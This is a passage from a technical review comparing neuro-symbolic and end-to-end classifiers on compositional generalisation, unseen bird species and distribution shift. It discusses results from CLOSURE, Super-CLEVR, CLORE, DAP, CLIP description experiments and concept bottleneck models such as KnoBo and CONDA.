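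Performance on negation depended partly on training. Ghosh and colleagues fixed the quantifier strengths in advance, then trained LaSQuE on tasks without negation before tasks with it. Accuracy on the hardest negated tasks rose by 17.11 points, far more than with a similar curriculum for AND and OR. Like ExEnt, LaSQuE has a built-in rule for negated labels, such as "not foo", so its network only has to learn negated conditions, such as "hands not equal to 2".

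### Familiar phrases in new questions

Most other tests of this kind use questions about pictures, with the question in place of the explanation and the answer in place of the label. Each question in CLEVR, the collection of computer-generated scenes on which the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner was trained, was generated from a short program. For "What colour is the cube behind the red ball?", the program finds the red ball, finds what is behind it, keeps the cube and reads off its colour. Several systems answer 97 to 99% of CLEVR's questions correctly.

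*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such systems could handle familiar phrases in new places. CLEVR has phrases such as "the same size as the red object" and questions with "or", but it never puts such a phrase inside an "or" question. *CLOSURE* does, for example by asking for the number of "cubes or cylinders that are the same size as the red object". It has seven new types of question, all about the same kind of picture as in CLEVR.

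FiLM and MAC are end-to-end networks. NS-VQA is a rule-composing system that turns the picture into a list of objects and attributes, turns the question into a program, and runs the program exactly. Neural module networks (NMNs) fall in between, because a program determines which modules to connect but each module is a small learned network. All the program-based systems, unlike FiLM and MAC, had the true programs for CLEVR's 700,000 training questions. At test time they had to predict the programs, except in two extra runs where the researchers supplied them. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent.

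| System | Program at test time | Four types without AND or OR | Three types with AND or OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | None | 71.9 | 37.0 |
| MAC | None | 76.8 | 69.8 |
| NS-VQA | Predicted | 96.8 | 51.1 |
| Tensor-NMN | Predicted | 88.6 | 32.4 |
| Vector-NMN | Predicted | 96.1 | 48.3 |
| Tensor-NMN | Supplied | 89.8 | 52.5 |
| Vector-NMN | Supplied | 98.5 | 88.8 |

NS-VQA beat MAC by 20 points on questions without AND or OR and lost to it by almost 19 on questions with them. Although NS-VQA computes AND and OR exactly, its learned parser wrote the wrong programs for sentences with an unfamiliar structure, and this caused its mistakes. Rocha and colleagues' propagation rule predicts this, since an answer is subject to the limits of every fitted part behind it. The results also varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 27 and 28 points on the two types of OR question.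 CLORE has a milder version of the parsing problem because it only chooses among seven templates, but it can still choose the wrong one.

Tensor-NMN did badly on AND and OR even when it was given the true program. Its modules pass large blocks of numbers to each other, and Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that this made them work poorly in new arrangements. They built Vector-NMN, whose modules pass on only a short list of numbers, and accuracy with supplied programs rose from 52.5% to 88.8%. A classifier like CLORE passes on even less, a single score per attribute.

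Tensor-NMN did better in *Systematic Generalization* (2018), an earlier study by some of the same researchers. That study used simpler questions about whether one object stood in a certain relation to another, and held out most pairs of objects from training. Tensor-NMN answered perfectly on the new pairs when its modules formed a tree, while several other models did much worse. Bahdanau and colleagues could not explain why this result did not carry over to the later study. The failure shows at least that a correct structure is not enough if the learned modules have adapted to the ones they are usually combined with.

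They also gave each system 36 examples of every new question type. Without programs for these examples, NS-VQA had to search for programs that gave the right answers. It scored at least 99.5% on six of the seven types but only 51.2% on the type with AND, because the parser assigned the correct program such a low probability that the search never tried it. MAC improved more evenly, reaching 93.0% on the AND questions but staying near 80% on some of the others. When NS-VQA also received the new programs, it scored 100% on every type.

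### One shift at a time

*CLOSURE* changes only the questions. *Super-CLEVR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) replaces CLEVR's solids with model vehicles and varies four things separately: how complicated the pictures are; how many unnecessary words the questions contain; how common each shape, colour and material is; and which colours go with which shapes.

They compared FiLM and mDETR, a larger end-to-end network pretrained on 1.3 million pairs of images and texts, with three program-based systems. NSCL, the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, learns its concepts from answers. NSVQA, the NS-VQA of the previous test, learns its object and attribute detectors separately from the questions. P-NSVQA is a new version of NSVQA that keeps track of uncertainty. If a detector gives an object a 55% chance of being a bus and a 45% chance of being a car, NSVQA records only a bus, so it can't find a car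 when the question is about one. P-NSVQA keeps both possibilities and multiplies the probabilities along the steps of the program.

All three program-based systems trained with the true programs. The researchers considered this a small advantage because even a simple parser predicts the programs with over 99% accuracy. That judgement is fair here because the questions keep their familiar forms, but it would not be on *CLOSURE*. mDETR also had extra help from labels linking words in the questions to regions of the picture. Each cell below gives accuracy on the kind of data used in training, then accuracy after the shift.

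| Change from training to test | FiLM | mDETR | NSCL | NSVQA | P-NSVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vehicles to textured, multicoloured ones | 60.0 → 56.0 | 93.4 → 79.7 | 95.1 → 76.9 | 95.2 → 73.1 | 96.8 → 79.8 |
| Many redundant words to none | 71.5 → 53.5 | 90.4 → 66.3 | 91.2 → 90.3 | 92.8 → 92.7 | 95.7 → 95.4 |
| Common concepts become rare, and rare ones common | 63.0 → 46.7 | 90.7 → 57.0 | 91.1 → 55.1 | 92.5 → 71.3 | 95.3 → 79.7 |
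| One skewed set of shape and colour pairings to another | 60.6 → 57.4 | 82.5 → 77.4 | 87.2 → 81.6 | 90.0 → 89.3 | 94.5 → 93.5 |

The advantage of programs is clearest when redundant words are removed. In "the large bus behind the cyan car", the words after "bus" are unnecessary if there is only one bus. Leaving them out only removes a step from the program, but mDETR's score fell by 24 points when such words were removed.

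Running explicit programs did not help with more complicated pictures, because a program can't correct a detector that has never seen, for example, a chequered bus. When common and rare concepts changed places, NSCL's accuracy fell as much as mDETR's, while NSVQA's fell much less. NSCL and NSVQA both run explicit programs, so the difference probably comes from how they learned their detectors. NSCL learns from answers, so it can also learn which answers are common. Tracking uncertainty helped further, and P-NSVQA, which does this, had the highest accuracy in every row after the shift.

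Li and colleagues rank NSVQA as less robust to new pairings than either end-to-end network, but their ranking probably counts the effect of harder pictures as an effect of new pairings. It depends heavily on tests in which systems trained on random pairings were given skewed ones, where NSVQA fell from 92.8% to 78.7%. NSVQA fell almost as far, to 79.7%, when the pairings stayed random and the pictures went from medium to hard. For all five systems, accuracy after these two changes differs by about a point or less, so the skewed sets probably used the hard pictures. The last row of the table avoids this problem by comparing one skewed set with another. In that comparison, NSVQA and P-NSVQA lost only about a point, while the other three systems lost between 3 and 6.

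These results come mostly from single training runs on artificial pictures. Li and colleagues also removed redundant words from questions about real photographs in the GQA dataset. mDETR's accuracy fell by 14.6 points from 61.7%, while P-NSVQA's fell by only 5.8 points from 39.7%. P-NSVQA still scored well below mDETR because of its weaker vision.

### Networks that have to learn NOT

The program-based systems in the picture tests start with operators that someone has named or defined for them. Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025), in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, studied ordinary networks that must learn the meanings of AND, OR, NOT and two other operators from 800,000 solved examples. The network receives a formula, such as "not a, and either b or c", and must output values that make it true, such as a = false and b = true.

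The researchers removed one combination at a time from the training data and tested the networks on it. Where they could, they replaced it with an equivalent, such as "not a and not b" for "not (a or b)", so the networks still saw formulas with the same meaning. They tested two kinds of transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), a graph network and a recurrent network.

Most of the combinations left out of training caused little trouble. Networks that had never seen NOT applied to the variable b could still apply it, and most could use AND in a combination they hadn't seen. Applying NOT to an operator they had never seen negated was much harder. After training without "not (a or b)", none of the four types of network could solve that formula, even when it wasn't part of a larger one. One transformer wrongly answered a = true and b = false. Standard transformers often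 answered as if the NOT weren't there. The recurrent network did better with some negated operators, but no design could handle all of them.

The networks appear to have learned a separate negation for each operator. A symbolic program defines NOT once, as swapping true and false, and can then apply it to anything. The study didn't test a symbolic program against the networks, but a symbolic solver produced the training answers, so one would certainly have done better. The networks had at most 1.8 million parameters, so the finding may not hold for large models trained on far more varied material. It is consistent with ExEnt's trouble with negation. Ghosh and colleagues had success with a better order of training, which suggests that the problem can be at least partly fixed.

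### Learning the rule from examples

*Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies* (Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael, 2026) tested both kinds of classifier without giving either one the rules. Each input was a row of eight handwritten digits, where a 1 stood for true and a 2 for false. A list of rules decided the label, with later rules overriding earlier ones, as in "if the fifth and sixth are false, answer no, unless the seventh is true".

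The neuro-symbolic system starts with an empty list of rules and a network that can't read digits. In each generation it makes many copies of itself, adds a different rule to most of them, trains them all and keeps one of the best. The network trains on the digit readings that would explain each label under the current rules. The end-to-end competitor uses the same image-reading network with a few extra layers and trains directly on the labels.

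Across 150 runs with 30 hidden lists, the median accuracy of the neuro-symbolic system approached 99%, and that of the end-to-end network was above 98%. The rules therefore brought no real gain in accuracy, and they required a great deal of computing. The end-to-end network trained once, for 100 passes through the data, whereas the neuro-symbolic system trained a whole population of networks in every generation, for up to 500 generations. However, it also produced a list of rules that a person can read and edit.

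The test barely measures generalisation. Eight true-or-false digits allow only 256 combinations, and there were 20,000 training examples, so each combination that occurred appeared at least 78 times on average. Only the handwriting was new at test time. A fairer test of composition would withhold some combinations from training.

Some end-to-end networks never learned the task properly. The neuro-symbolic system sometimes got stuck when it added a rule with conditions that were all true or all false. The network could then classify every digit as a 1, for example, so that the rule applied to every input and the system always gave the more common label. In one run this lasted from generation 3 to generation 21. Most runs that got stuck eventually recovered.

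### Detectors that need no special training

If the rule is available, the remaining problem is to detect the attributes. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this. Scallop trains detectors for one task, using only the final answers and a supplied program. The other method prompts a foundation model, a large network already trained on very broad data, with a few examples so that it names the attributes without further training, then runs the same program on its answers. Because both methods use the program, this is a comparison between two kinds of rule-composing system.

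| Task | Scallop | Gemini 2.0 Flash with the program | Best foundation model with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding five handwritten digits | 97.5% | 81.5% | 86.0% |
| Handwritten arithmetic | 96.6% | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| Family relations in a story | 40.0% | 76.0% | 79.0% |
| CLEVR questions | 75.0% | 76.5% | 90.0% |
| Naming a plant from a leaf | 81.1% | 40.5% | 50.9% |

Scallop won on the digits, arithmetic and leaves, and lost on the stories and CLEVR. The larger foundation models generally did better than the smaller ones. All of them are now old, so current models would probably close some of the gaps.

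Scallop's detectors were more sensitive to noise. Adding 3% random noise to the images lowered its accuracy on handwritten arithmetic by 21 points and the foundation model's by 6. On leaves, the drops were 11 and 6 points. Scallop would still lead on both tasks after these losses, with about 76% against 65% on the arithmetic. On adding digits, though, it fell behind even when the noise was too faint to make the digits hard to read.

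Stein and colleagues also asked Gemini to answer the questions without the program, reasoning step by step in words. This comparison tests explicit structure more directly, because the same model interprets the input in both cases. Accuracy was higher with the program on both family relations and CLEVR, and it changed less as the questions needed more steps. Without the program, Gemini had to work out the reasoning itself, so part of the gain comes from being given the correct rule.

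Some of Scallop's correct answers came from wrong attributes, as the theory of reasoning shortcuts would predict. In the cases that Scallop got right and Gemini with the program got wrong, Scallop had the correct attributes 14% of the time on CLEVR and never on family relations. These cases are a selected group, so the share with correct attributes could be much higher among all of Scallop's correct answers.

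No correct attributes were available for the leaves, so ten people judged a sample of Scallop's readings. They rejected 59% of its descriptions of leaf edges and 60% of its descriptions of shapes, even though every one had led to the right plant. They hardly agreed with each other on texture. The supplied program, a decision tree from a plant database, used edge, shape and texture, which are often impossible to make out in a photograph. Gemini described one leaf as smooth-edged, which was reasonable given the picture, but the species has fine teeth along the edge, so the program gave the wrong name.

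## Tests on images: unseen species and shifted pictures

Most experiments on images of natural categories test either whether a classifier can recognise species it was not trained on or whether it stays accurate when the pictures change.

### CLORE on unseen birds

To test CLORE on photographs, Han and colleagues built a dataset called CUB-Explanations. It pairs CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species, with 991 sentences from Wikipedia about the birds' visible features. Each species has one to eight sentences. The classifiers trained on 150 species and then had to recognise the other 50 from their sentences.

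At test time, all 200 species were possible answers, a setting known as generalised zero-shot classification. This is harder than choosing among the 50 new species, because classifiers tend to mistake a new bird for one from training. It also calls for a suitable summary score. A classifier that never names a new species can still have a respectable average, so researchers use the harmonic mean of its accuracy on unseen species (U) and on seen species (S):

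H = 2US / (U + S).

A classifier that scores 0% on unseen species and 80% on seen ones has an ordinary average of 40% but a harmonic mean of 0%. If it scored 40% on both, the ordinary average and the harmonic mean would both be 40%.

| Classifier | Unseen species | Seen species | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-VAEGAN, without CLIP | 4.7 | 39.1 | 8.3 |
| CLORE, without CLIP | 6.6 | 51.1 | 11.7 |
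| CLIP, only the last layer tuned | 34.3 | 41.2 | 37.4 |
| CLIP, fully tuned | 29.9 | 66.9 | 41.3 |
| CLORE, with CLIP | 39.1 | 65.8 | 49.1 |

Han and colleagues adapted TF-VAEGAN, an earlier system for recognising unseen bird species, to use the Wikipedia sentences. The methods in the last three rows start from CLIP, the network trained on captioned images.

CLORE has the highest accuracy on unseen species both with and without CLIP. CLORE and fully tuned CLIP are almost equally accurate on familiar birds, but CLORE is 9.2 points better on new ones. Tuning all of CLIP's parameters on 150 species evidently made it worse at recognising other species. CLORE's training also adjusted all its parameters, but only in a second phase. The image and text encoders stayed fixed in the first phase, which may have preserved some of what CLIP had already learned.

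The result comes from only 50 unseen species and a single random seed. If each species has about the same number of photographs, recognising one more species perfectly adds 2 points. CLORE's lead over TF-VAEGAN is therefore equivalent to about one species, and its lead over CLIP with a tuned last layer is equivalent to two or three.

Han and colleagues did not test CLORE-plain, the version that adds attribute scores, on the birds, so we can't tell whether AND and OR contributed to the result. They also did not test the original CLIP. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) report in *Waffling around for Performance* that one version of CLIP classifies 51.3% of the CUB photographs correctly with no tuning, given only the names of the 200 species. If it did equally well on both groups of species, its harmonic mean would also be 51.3%, slightly above CLORE's.

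That comparison is rough, because the two teams may have used different versions of CLIP and one used species names where the other used descriptions, but it still affects how to interpret the table. CLIP could probably recognise many of the 50 "unseen" species before the experiment, since captioned photographs of them are common on the web. CLORE may have lost less of this ability than the other tuned models, which is useful but isn't the same as learning to recognise a new bird from a written description.

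### Separate attribute detectors

Results from the years before CLIP are much less favourable to explicit attributes. In 2009 Lampert and colleagues introduced direct attribute prediction (DAP), which trains a separate detector for every attribute and then looks for the category whose attributes best fit the detectors' answers. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, give its score for a category c as

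score(c) = the product over all attributes m of p(aₘᶜ | x) / p(aₘᶜ).

Here aₘᶜ is the value of attribute m for that category, p(aₘᶜ | x) is the detector's probability of that value in image x, and p(aₘᶜ) is how common the value is among the training categories. Suppose a tenth of the training species have yellow eyes and half have long tails, and the detectors give one photograph a probability of 0.6 for yellow eyes and 0.9 for a long tail. A species with both attributes scores (0.6/0.1) × (0.9/0.5) = 10.8. A species with a long tail but no yellow eyes scores (0.4/0.9) × (0.9/0.5) = 0.8. Dividing by p(aₘᶜ) gives rare attributes more weight. DAP also uses the absence of an attribute as evidence, which CLORE's templates cannot do.

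Xian and colleagues compared DAP with methods that learn to match images and categories directly. One, ALE, represents an image as a vector θ(x) and a category as its list of attribute values φ(y), and scores the match as θ(x)ᵀWφ(y). Training adjusts the matrix W so that the correct category ranks above the others. ALE uses the same attribute lists as DAP, but its training doesn't require it to get any particular attribute right. Another, SYNC, builds a classifier for each new category by blending a set of learned base classifiers. On CUB, where each species has a list of 312 attributes, the percentage accuracies were as follows.

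| Method | Unseen species, choosing among 50 | Unseen species, choosing among 200 | Seen species, choosing among 200 | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | 40.0 | 1.7 | 67.9 | 3.3 |
| ALE | 54.9 | 23.7 | 62.8 | 34.4 |
| SYNC | 55.6 | 11.5 | 70.9 | 19.8 |

DAP does tolerably well when it only has to choose among the new species, and two of the methods that learn a direct mapping did worse on that test (34.6% and 33.3%). But when the training species are also possible answers, DAP almost never names a new one, and its accuracy on unseen animals was 0.0% on two collections of animal photographs.

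Xian and colleagues attribute the weakness of such two-stage methods to the fact that they learn to predict attributes but have to choose a category. The detectors' errors may also favour familiar species. If a new bird looks like a training species, each detector may give that species' value, even for attributes on which the two birds differ. DAP then multiplies hundreds of these outputs as if they were independent, so it counts the same resemblance many times.

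These results are strong evidence against learning the detectors separately and having the classifier multiply their outputs, but weaker evidence against explicit composition in general. CLORE learns to match attributes by being trained to predict the category, so its training is more like ALE's than DAP's.

Even so, CLORE without CLIP recognised only 6.6% of unseen birds, while ALE recognised 23.7%. Both used features from ResNet, a common type of image network, and trained on 150 species. The two tests may differ in their details, but ALE had 312 numbers describing each species and CLORE had about five sentences. The completeness of the description probably matters more here than how the classifier combines the description's parts.

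Xian and colleagues also found that many "unseen" categories in earlier work were not new. ResNet had first been trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that included six of the ten test animals in one popular benchmark. When the researchers chose test animals that were not in ImageNet, DAP's accuracy fell from 57.1% to 44.1% and SYNC's from 72.2% to 54.0%. The problem was small on CUB, because only one of the 50 test species, the indigo bunting, was in ImageNet. The same check is far harder for CLIP, because its training images had free-form captions instead of a fixed list of categories.

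### Random words in place of descriptions

CLIP also made it possible to classify by description without training any attribute detectors. *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (2022) describes a method that prompts a language model, GPT-3, for a list of features useful for distinguishing a category in a photograph, such as colours, shapes and parts. GPT-3 was trained only on text, but people who had seen the things they described wrote much of that text. CLIP then compares the photograph with a phrase for each feature, such as "sage thrasher, which has yellow eyes", and the category's score is the average of these comparisons.

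Like CLORE-plain, the method adds up scores for named attributes, and a person can read each score. It also improves accuracy slightly. A reader would naturally conclude that CLIP recognises the bird partly by its yellow eyes.

Roth and colleagues tested this conclusion by replacing the descriptions with nonsense. They had noticed that GPT-3's descriptions were often unsuitable. It described one food as both "steamed" and "fried", another as having "a sour and spicy smell", and Peking duck, in a collection of food photographs, as having "webbed feet". In one control they gave every category the same few GPT-3 descriptions, chosen at random. In another they used random words and strings of characters, such as "foot loud" and "jmhj, !J#m". The table gives percentage accuracy for one version of CLIP.

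| Text that CLIP compares with the photograph | CUB birds | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 51.3 | 57.3 |
| Name and GPT-3's descriptions | 52.5 | 58.6 |
| Name and one random set of descriptions for all categories | 52.6 | 58.2 |
| Name and random words or characters | 52.4 | 58.6 |
| Name and general kind ("a photo of a bird: a sage thrasher") | 52.2 | 59.0 |

Random text produced the entire gain. Roth and colleagues think that averaging over many versions of a phrase gives a steadier estimate of how CLIP represents the category's name, regardless of the versions' content. Adding the word "bird" helped nearly as much as adding a full list of features. Across the eight datasets, naming the broader category helped slightly more than listing features, partly because it settles ambiguities such as whether a "boxer" is a dog or an athlete.

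With two other versions of CLIP, the descriptions did beat random text, by 0.2 and 0.6 points on average. When Roth and colleagues combined the descriptions with random text and the general kind, average accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.2%, but accuracy on the birds stayed at 52.8%.

Another test by Roth and colleagues is less convincing. They scored each category by its best-matching description instead of the average, and accuracy fell. They argue that picking the most suitable description should have helped if the descriptions carried useful meaning. But a bird should have all the features described for its species, and taking the best match requires only one. Any species that shares a single feature with the bird in the photograph can therefore score highly, even if CLIP understands every description perfectly.

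Given the random-text result, a readable list of matching attributes is still poor evidence that a classifier uses those attributes, even when accuracy also improves. However, every phrase in these experiments contained the category's name, and CLIP had already learned many of the names, so the experiments don't show how well CLIP would use a description on its own.

This matters for CUB-Explanations because the sentence that Han and colleagues use as their main example begins "The sage thrasher has". If the dataset's other sentences also contain species names, a classifier built on CLIP could rely on the names and ignore the rest. Researchers could easily check this by deleting the names, or by swapping the descriptions of different species while keeping the names in place. If accuracy stayed the same after the swap, the descriptions could not be responsible for it.

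### Concept bottlenecks on medical scans

Research on shifted pictures has mostly used concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. These models score an image on named concepts, or attributes, and predict the label from those scores alone. They are closely related to CLORE, but they usually combine the scores in a weighted sum, with weights learned from labelled examples, whereas CLORE uses a tree of AND and OR taken from an explanation. They also aren't designed for categories with no examples. Supporters expect them to be robust because the image can affect the label only through the concepts. If none of the concepts involves sagebrush, changing the vegetation behind a bird shouldn't affect the label.

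Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, tested this idea on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. In one dataset, for example, they took all the positive training cases from one sex and all the negative ones from the other, then reversed the pairing in the test set. A classifier that relied on the patient's sex would do very well on data like its training set but get almost everything wrong on the reversed data. They made five such datasets for each type of image, using sex, age, race or skin colour, the patient's position, the place of the lesion on the body, and the source of the pictures.

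The bottleneck model KnoBo takes its concepts from medical literature. GPT-4 reads passages from articles in PubMed, a database of medical research, and writes 150 questions such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" For X-rays, another language model answers each question for 377,110 images by reading the doctors' reports, and KnoBo trains one detector per question on the answers. A final layer then learns how to weight the detectors. A language model specifies in advance whether each weight should be positive or negative, and training penalises departures from those signs.

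| Classifier | X-rays, same pattern | X-rays, reversed | Skin, same pattern | Skin, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, fully tuned | 96.7 | 17.0 | 95.6 | 47.6 |
| Vision transformer, only the last layer trained | 95.2 | 30.7 | 91.9 | 52.1 |
| Same medical knowledge, no bottleneck | 86.9 | 55.1 | 88.9 | 59.1 |
| PCBM-h (KnoBo's concepts plus an opaque path) | 95.2 | 30.6 | 92.2 | 52.0 |
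| LaBo (concepts chosen using the trap data) | 93.5 | 34.8 | 89.9 | 51.4 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 86.0 | 70.5 |

KnoBo beat the fully tuned network, a vision transformer, by 41.8 points on reversed X-rays and 22.9 points on reversed skin images. It trailed the network by 7 to 10 points on data with the same pattern as training, where using the trap improves accuracy. On ordinary data with no trap, KnoBo did better on X-rays (73.1% against 70.2%) but worse on skin lesions (78.1% against 84.3%). Yang and colleagues blame the skin result on the lack of a large collection of skin images with text, which meant that GPT-4V, a model that describes pictures, had to write the captions.

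The classifier in the row without a bottleneck learned from the same data as KnoBo's detectors, but its final layer used the network's internal features instead of the concept scores. It achieved 38.1 of the 41.8 points gained on X-rays and 11.5 of the 22.9 gained on skin images. Most of the protection on X-rays therefore came from the medical knowledge, although the bottleneck also kept accuracy higher on ordinary scans (73.1% against 67.0%). The bottleneck seems to have mattered more on skin images, but most of its advantage there came from one of the five tests, in which the photographs were from hospitals in Barcelona and Vienna. KnoBo scored 77.5% on that test, and the version without a bottleneck scored 27.9%. KnoBo's average lead on the other four was under 4 points.

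PCBM-h uses the same concepts as KnoBo but adds a second path from image to label that bypasses them. On the reversed data, it did no better than an ordinary network with a newly trained last layer. A bottleneck can't keep out misleading information if the classifier has another way to get it. LaBo has no second path, but it chose concepts that were useful on the trap data, so some of them may have carried the misleading information.

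KnoBo's results on X-rays are less impressive than the averages suggest. Each test had two equally common answers, so guessing would score 50%. KnoBo scored 78.6% and 79.0% when the trap was sex or race, but 52.3% when it was the source of the scans, 45.3% when it was the patient's position, and 38.8% when it was age. The last two scores are below 50%, which means the trap still skewed KnoBo's answers, even though every concept was supposed to be a medical finding.

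Findings and ages may be related, since some conditions are more common in older people. The detectors may also respond to more than the concepts they are named after. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested whether a concept detector responds only to the part of an image that shows the concept. In one test they kept that part fixed and changed the rest of the image to move the detector's score as far as possible. Many detectors failed this and similar tests, even on data where using other parts of the image gave no advantage. A detector for "red fruit" may respond to a fruit bowl, and a detector for a lung finding could likewise respond to signs of the patient's age.

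### Matched classifiers on generated pictures

KnoBo differs from the networks it beat in both training data and design. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) made a more closely matched comparison between a standard classifier and a concept bottleneck, both built on the same pretrained image network, ResNet-50. They used CUB and RIVAL-10, a collection of photographs in ten easily distinguished categories such as ships and frogs.

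Their test pictures came from an image generator with a layer of named concepts inside it, 15 for CUB and 18 for RIVAL-10. This allowed two kinds of change. A geometric change nudges the random numbers from which the generator starts, which alters the whole picture slightly. A semantic change switches chosen concepts on or off before the generator draws the picture. Zhang and colleagues kept only pictures on which the two classifiers initially agreed, then measured several things:

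- the prediction flip rate, which is how often a classifier's answer changes;
- the concept flip rate, which is how many concepts change in the generated picture;
- the decision function sensitivity, which is how far the bottleneck's own concept scores move;
- the certified radius, which is the size of change that provably cannot alter the answer.

On CUB, the bottleneck changed its answer more often than the standard classifier did in all nine conditions, six of which are in the table. The p-values are adjusted for the nine comparisons, because making more comparisons raises the probability that at least one difference arises by chance.

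| Change to the picture | Standard classifier: answers changed (%) | Bottleneck: answers changed (%) | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small nudge (0.05) | 27.1 | 31.4 | 0.098 |
| Moderate nudge (0.3) | 74.6 | 76.6 | 0.098 |
| One concept switched | 42.7 | 45.0 | 0.098 |
| Two concepts switched | 58.4 | 60.9 | 0.073 |
| Five concepts switched | 77.7 | 80.1 | 0.032 |
| Ten concepts switched | 90.0 | 90.4 | 0.098 |

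Only the difference for five switched concepts is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The consistent direction of the differences suggests a small real disadvantage for the bottleneck. However, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the five random samples of 200 pictures were drawn from the same pool and can overlap, so they aren't fully independent.

Some changed answers may also be correct. If the generator gives a bird different eyes, a different breast and a different tail, it may have drawn a different species, and a good classifier should then change its answer. The nudges have the same problem to a lesser degree, since a moderate nudge changed about two of the 15 concepts on average. The flip rate measures stability, which is desirable only when the right answer stays the same.

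Zhang and colleagues conclude that how far the bottleneck's concept scores move explains its instability better than how many concepts change. A moderate nudge and two direct switches both altered about two concepts, but the bottleneck changed its answer 76.6% of the time after the nudge and 60.9% of the time after the switches. Its concept scores also moved further after the nudge (3.26 against 2.57).

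The certified radius comes from a technique called randomised smoothing. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. For the nudges, the guaranteed radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the amount of noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is about 0.15, and no shorter nudge can change the answer. On CUB with this amount of noise, the average radius was 0.103 for the standard classifier and 0.092 for the bottleneck. A similar guarantee against switched concepts was useless for both. The average number of switches it covered was below 0.01, so on almost every picture it could not rule out a different answer after a single switch.

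On RIVAL-10, neither classifier changed its answer more than 0.1% of the time after any nudge, so the test could hardly separate them. Zhang and colleagues therefore made the task harder by adding categories. With five that resembled the original ten, a moderate nudge changed the standard classifier's answer about 10% of the time and the bottleneck's about 7%. They suggest that bottlenecks are most useful when categories are similar, provided someone chooses the concepts carefully.

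CUB doesn't fit this suggestion very well, because its categories are 200 bird species and the bottleneck did slightly worse there. The choice of concepts may be the reason, since fifteen common attributes are probably too few to separate 200 species reliably, whereas 18 may be ample for fifteen categories. Adding concepts doesn't solve the problem by itself, though. With 27 concepts on the original RIVAL-10 task, the bottleneck was marginally more stable than the standard classifier after ten switches (9.3% against 9.4% of answers changed), and with 36 it was less stable (3.1% against 2.7%).

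The study also helps explain a disagreement in earlier work. According to Zhang and colleagues, Rasheed and colleagues reported in 2024 that bottlenecks made classifiers more robust, while Sinha and colleagues had argued in 2023 that bottlenecks could make classifiers less robust. Rasheed's team looked at final labels under weak to moderate attacks, which are small changes designed to cause errors. Sinha's team looked at the concepts, which were easy to disturb, and noted that a visible concept layer gives attackers a new target. Both findings can be right because a concept score can change without changing the label.

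When Zhang and colleagues searched for the most damaging changes instead of random ones, the bottleneck was more robust to nudges than the standard classifier but less robust to switched concepts. These results all come from generated pictures and bottlenecks added to an already trained network, so they may not hold for photographs or for bottlenecks trained from the start.

### Repairing a bottleneck after deployment

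Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, worked with existing image collections and found that bottlenecks often needed repair once the data changed. They distinguish three ways in which a bottleneck can fail:

- Noise or blur changes the concept scores, although the concepts in the picture are the same.
- The concepts really do change, for instance from a water background to a land background, and the final layer relies on the old relation between concepts and labels.
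- The list of concepts lacks something that the new data require, so no set of weights would work.

They tested three kinds of bottleneck. One used a general bank of named concepts, one learned its own concepts by maximising accuracy, and one used a list from GPT-3. They compared these with two opaque versions of a pretrained network such as CLIP, one without task-specific training ("zero-shot") and one with a newly trained final layer. Where a table cell has three numbers, they are for the general bank, the learned concepts and the GPT-3 list, in that order. All numbers are accuracies on the shifted data.

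| Shifted data | Zero-shot network | New final layer | Bottlenecks before repair | Bottlenecks after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (changed backgrounds) | 61.1 | 54.1 | 32.0, 45.0, 46.2 | 60.7, 61.1, 62.7 |
| Metashift (changed surroundings) | 94.7 | 80.4 | 84.5, 90.5, 83.7 | 93.7, 93.8, 93.9 |
| CIFAR-10-C (noise and blur) | 66.7 | 84.1 | 82.6, 89.8, 81.2 | 84.4, 85.1, 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100-C (noise and blur) | 51.9 | 55.3 | 51.5, 72.3, 52.2 | 53.9, 70.8, 54.8 |
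| Camelyon17 (tissue from other hospitals) | 84.6 | 93.7 | 89.7, 95.0, 91.8 | 91.2, 92.5, 93.2 |

The bottlenecks failed most clearly on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell water birds from land birds. All three scored about 98% or more on data like their training set, but fell below the 50% that guessing would give when the backgrounds changed. The opaque network with a new final layer dropped less, from 97.4% to 54.1%, but it too had learned to use the background. On the other datasets, the bottlenecks with named concepts were usually a little less accurate than the network with a new final layer, except on Metashift, where they were more accurate.

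The choice of concepts may explain why KnoBo's bottleneck helped with misleading data and these bottlenecks did not, since a bottleneck removes only the information that its concepts leave out. Choi and colleagues mention "grass" and "beach" as examples of concepts. If the final layer gives such concepts large weights, a bird's surroundings can affect the label as directly as they would in an opaque network. KnoBo's questions were about medical findings, which made this less likely.

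The repair method, CONDA, uses unlabelled pictures from the new source and has one step for each kind of failure. It adjusts the concept detectors so that their scores again resemble those from training, retrains the final layer, and then adds new concepts. Adjusting the detectors helped most with noise and blur, while the other two steps helped most when the backgrounds changed. On Waterbirds, CONDA raised the accuracy of the bottleneck with the general concept bank by 28.7 points.

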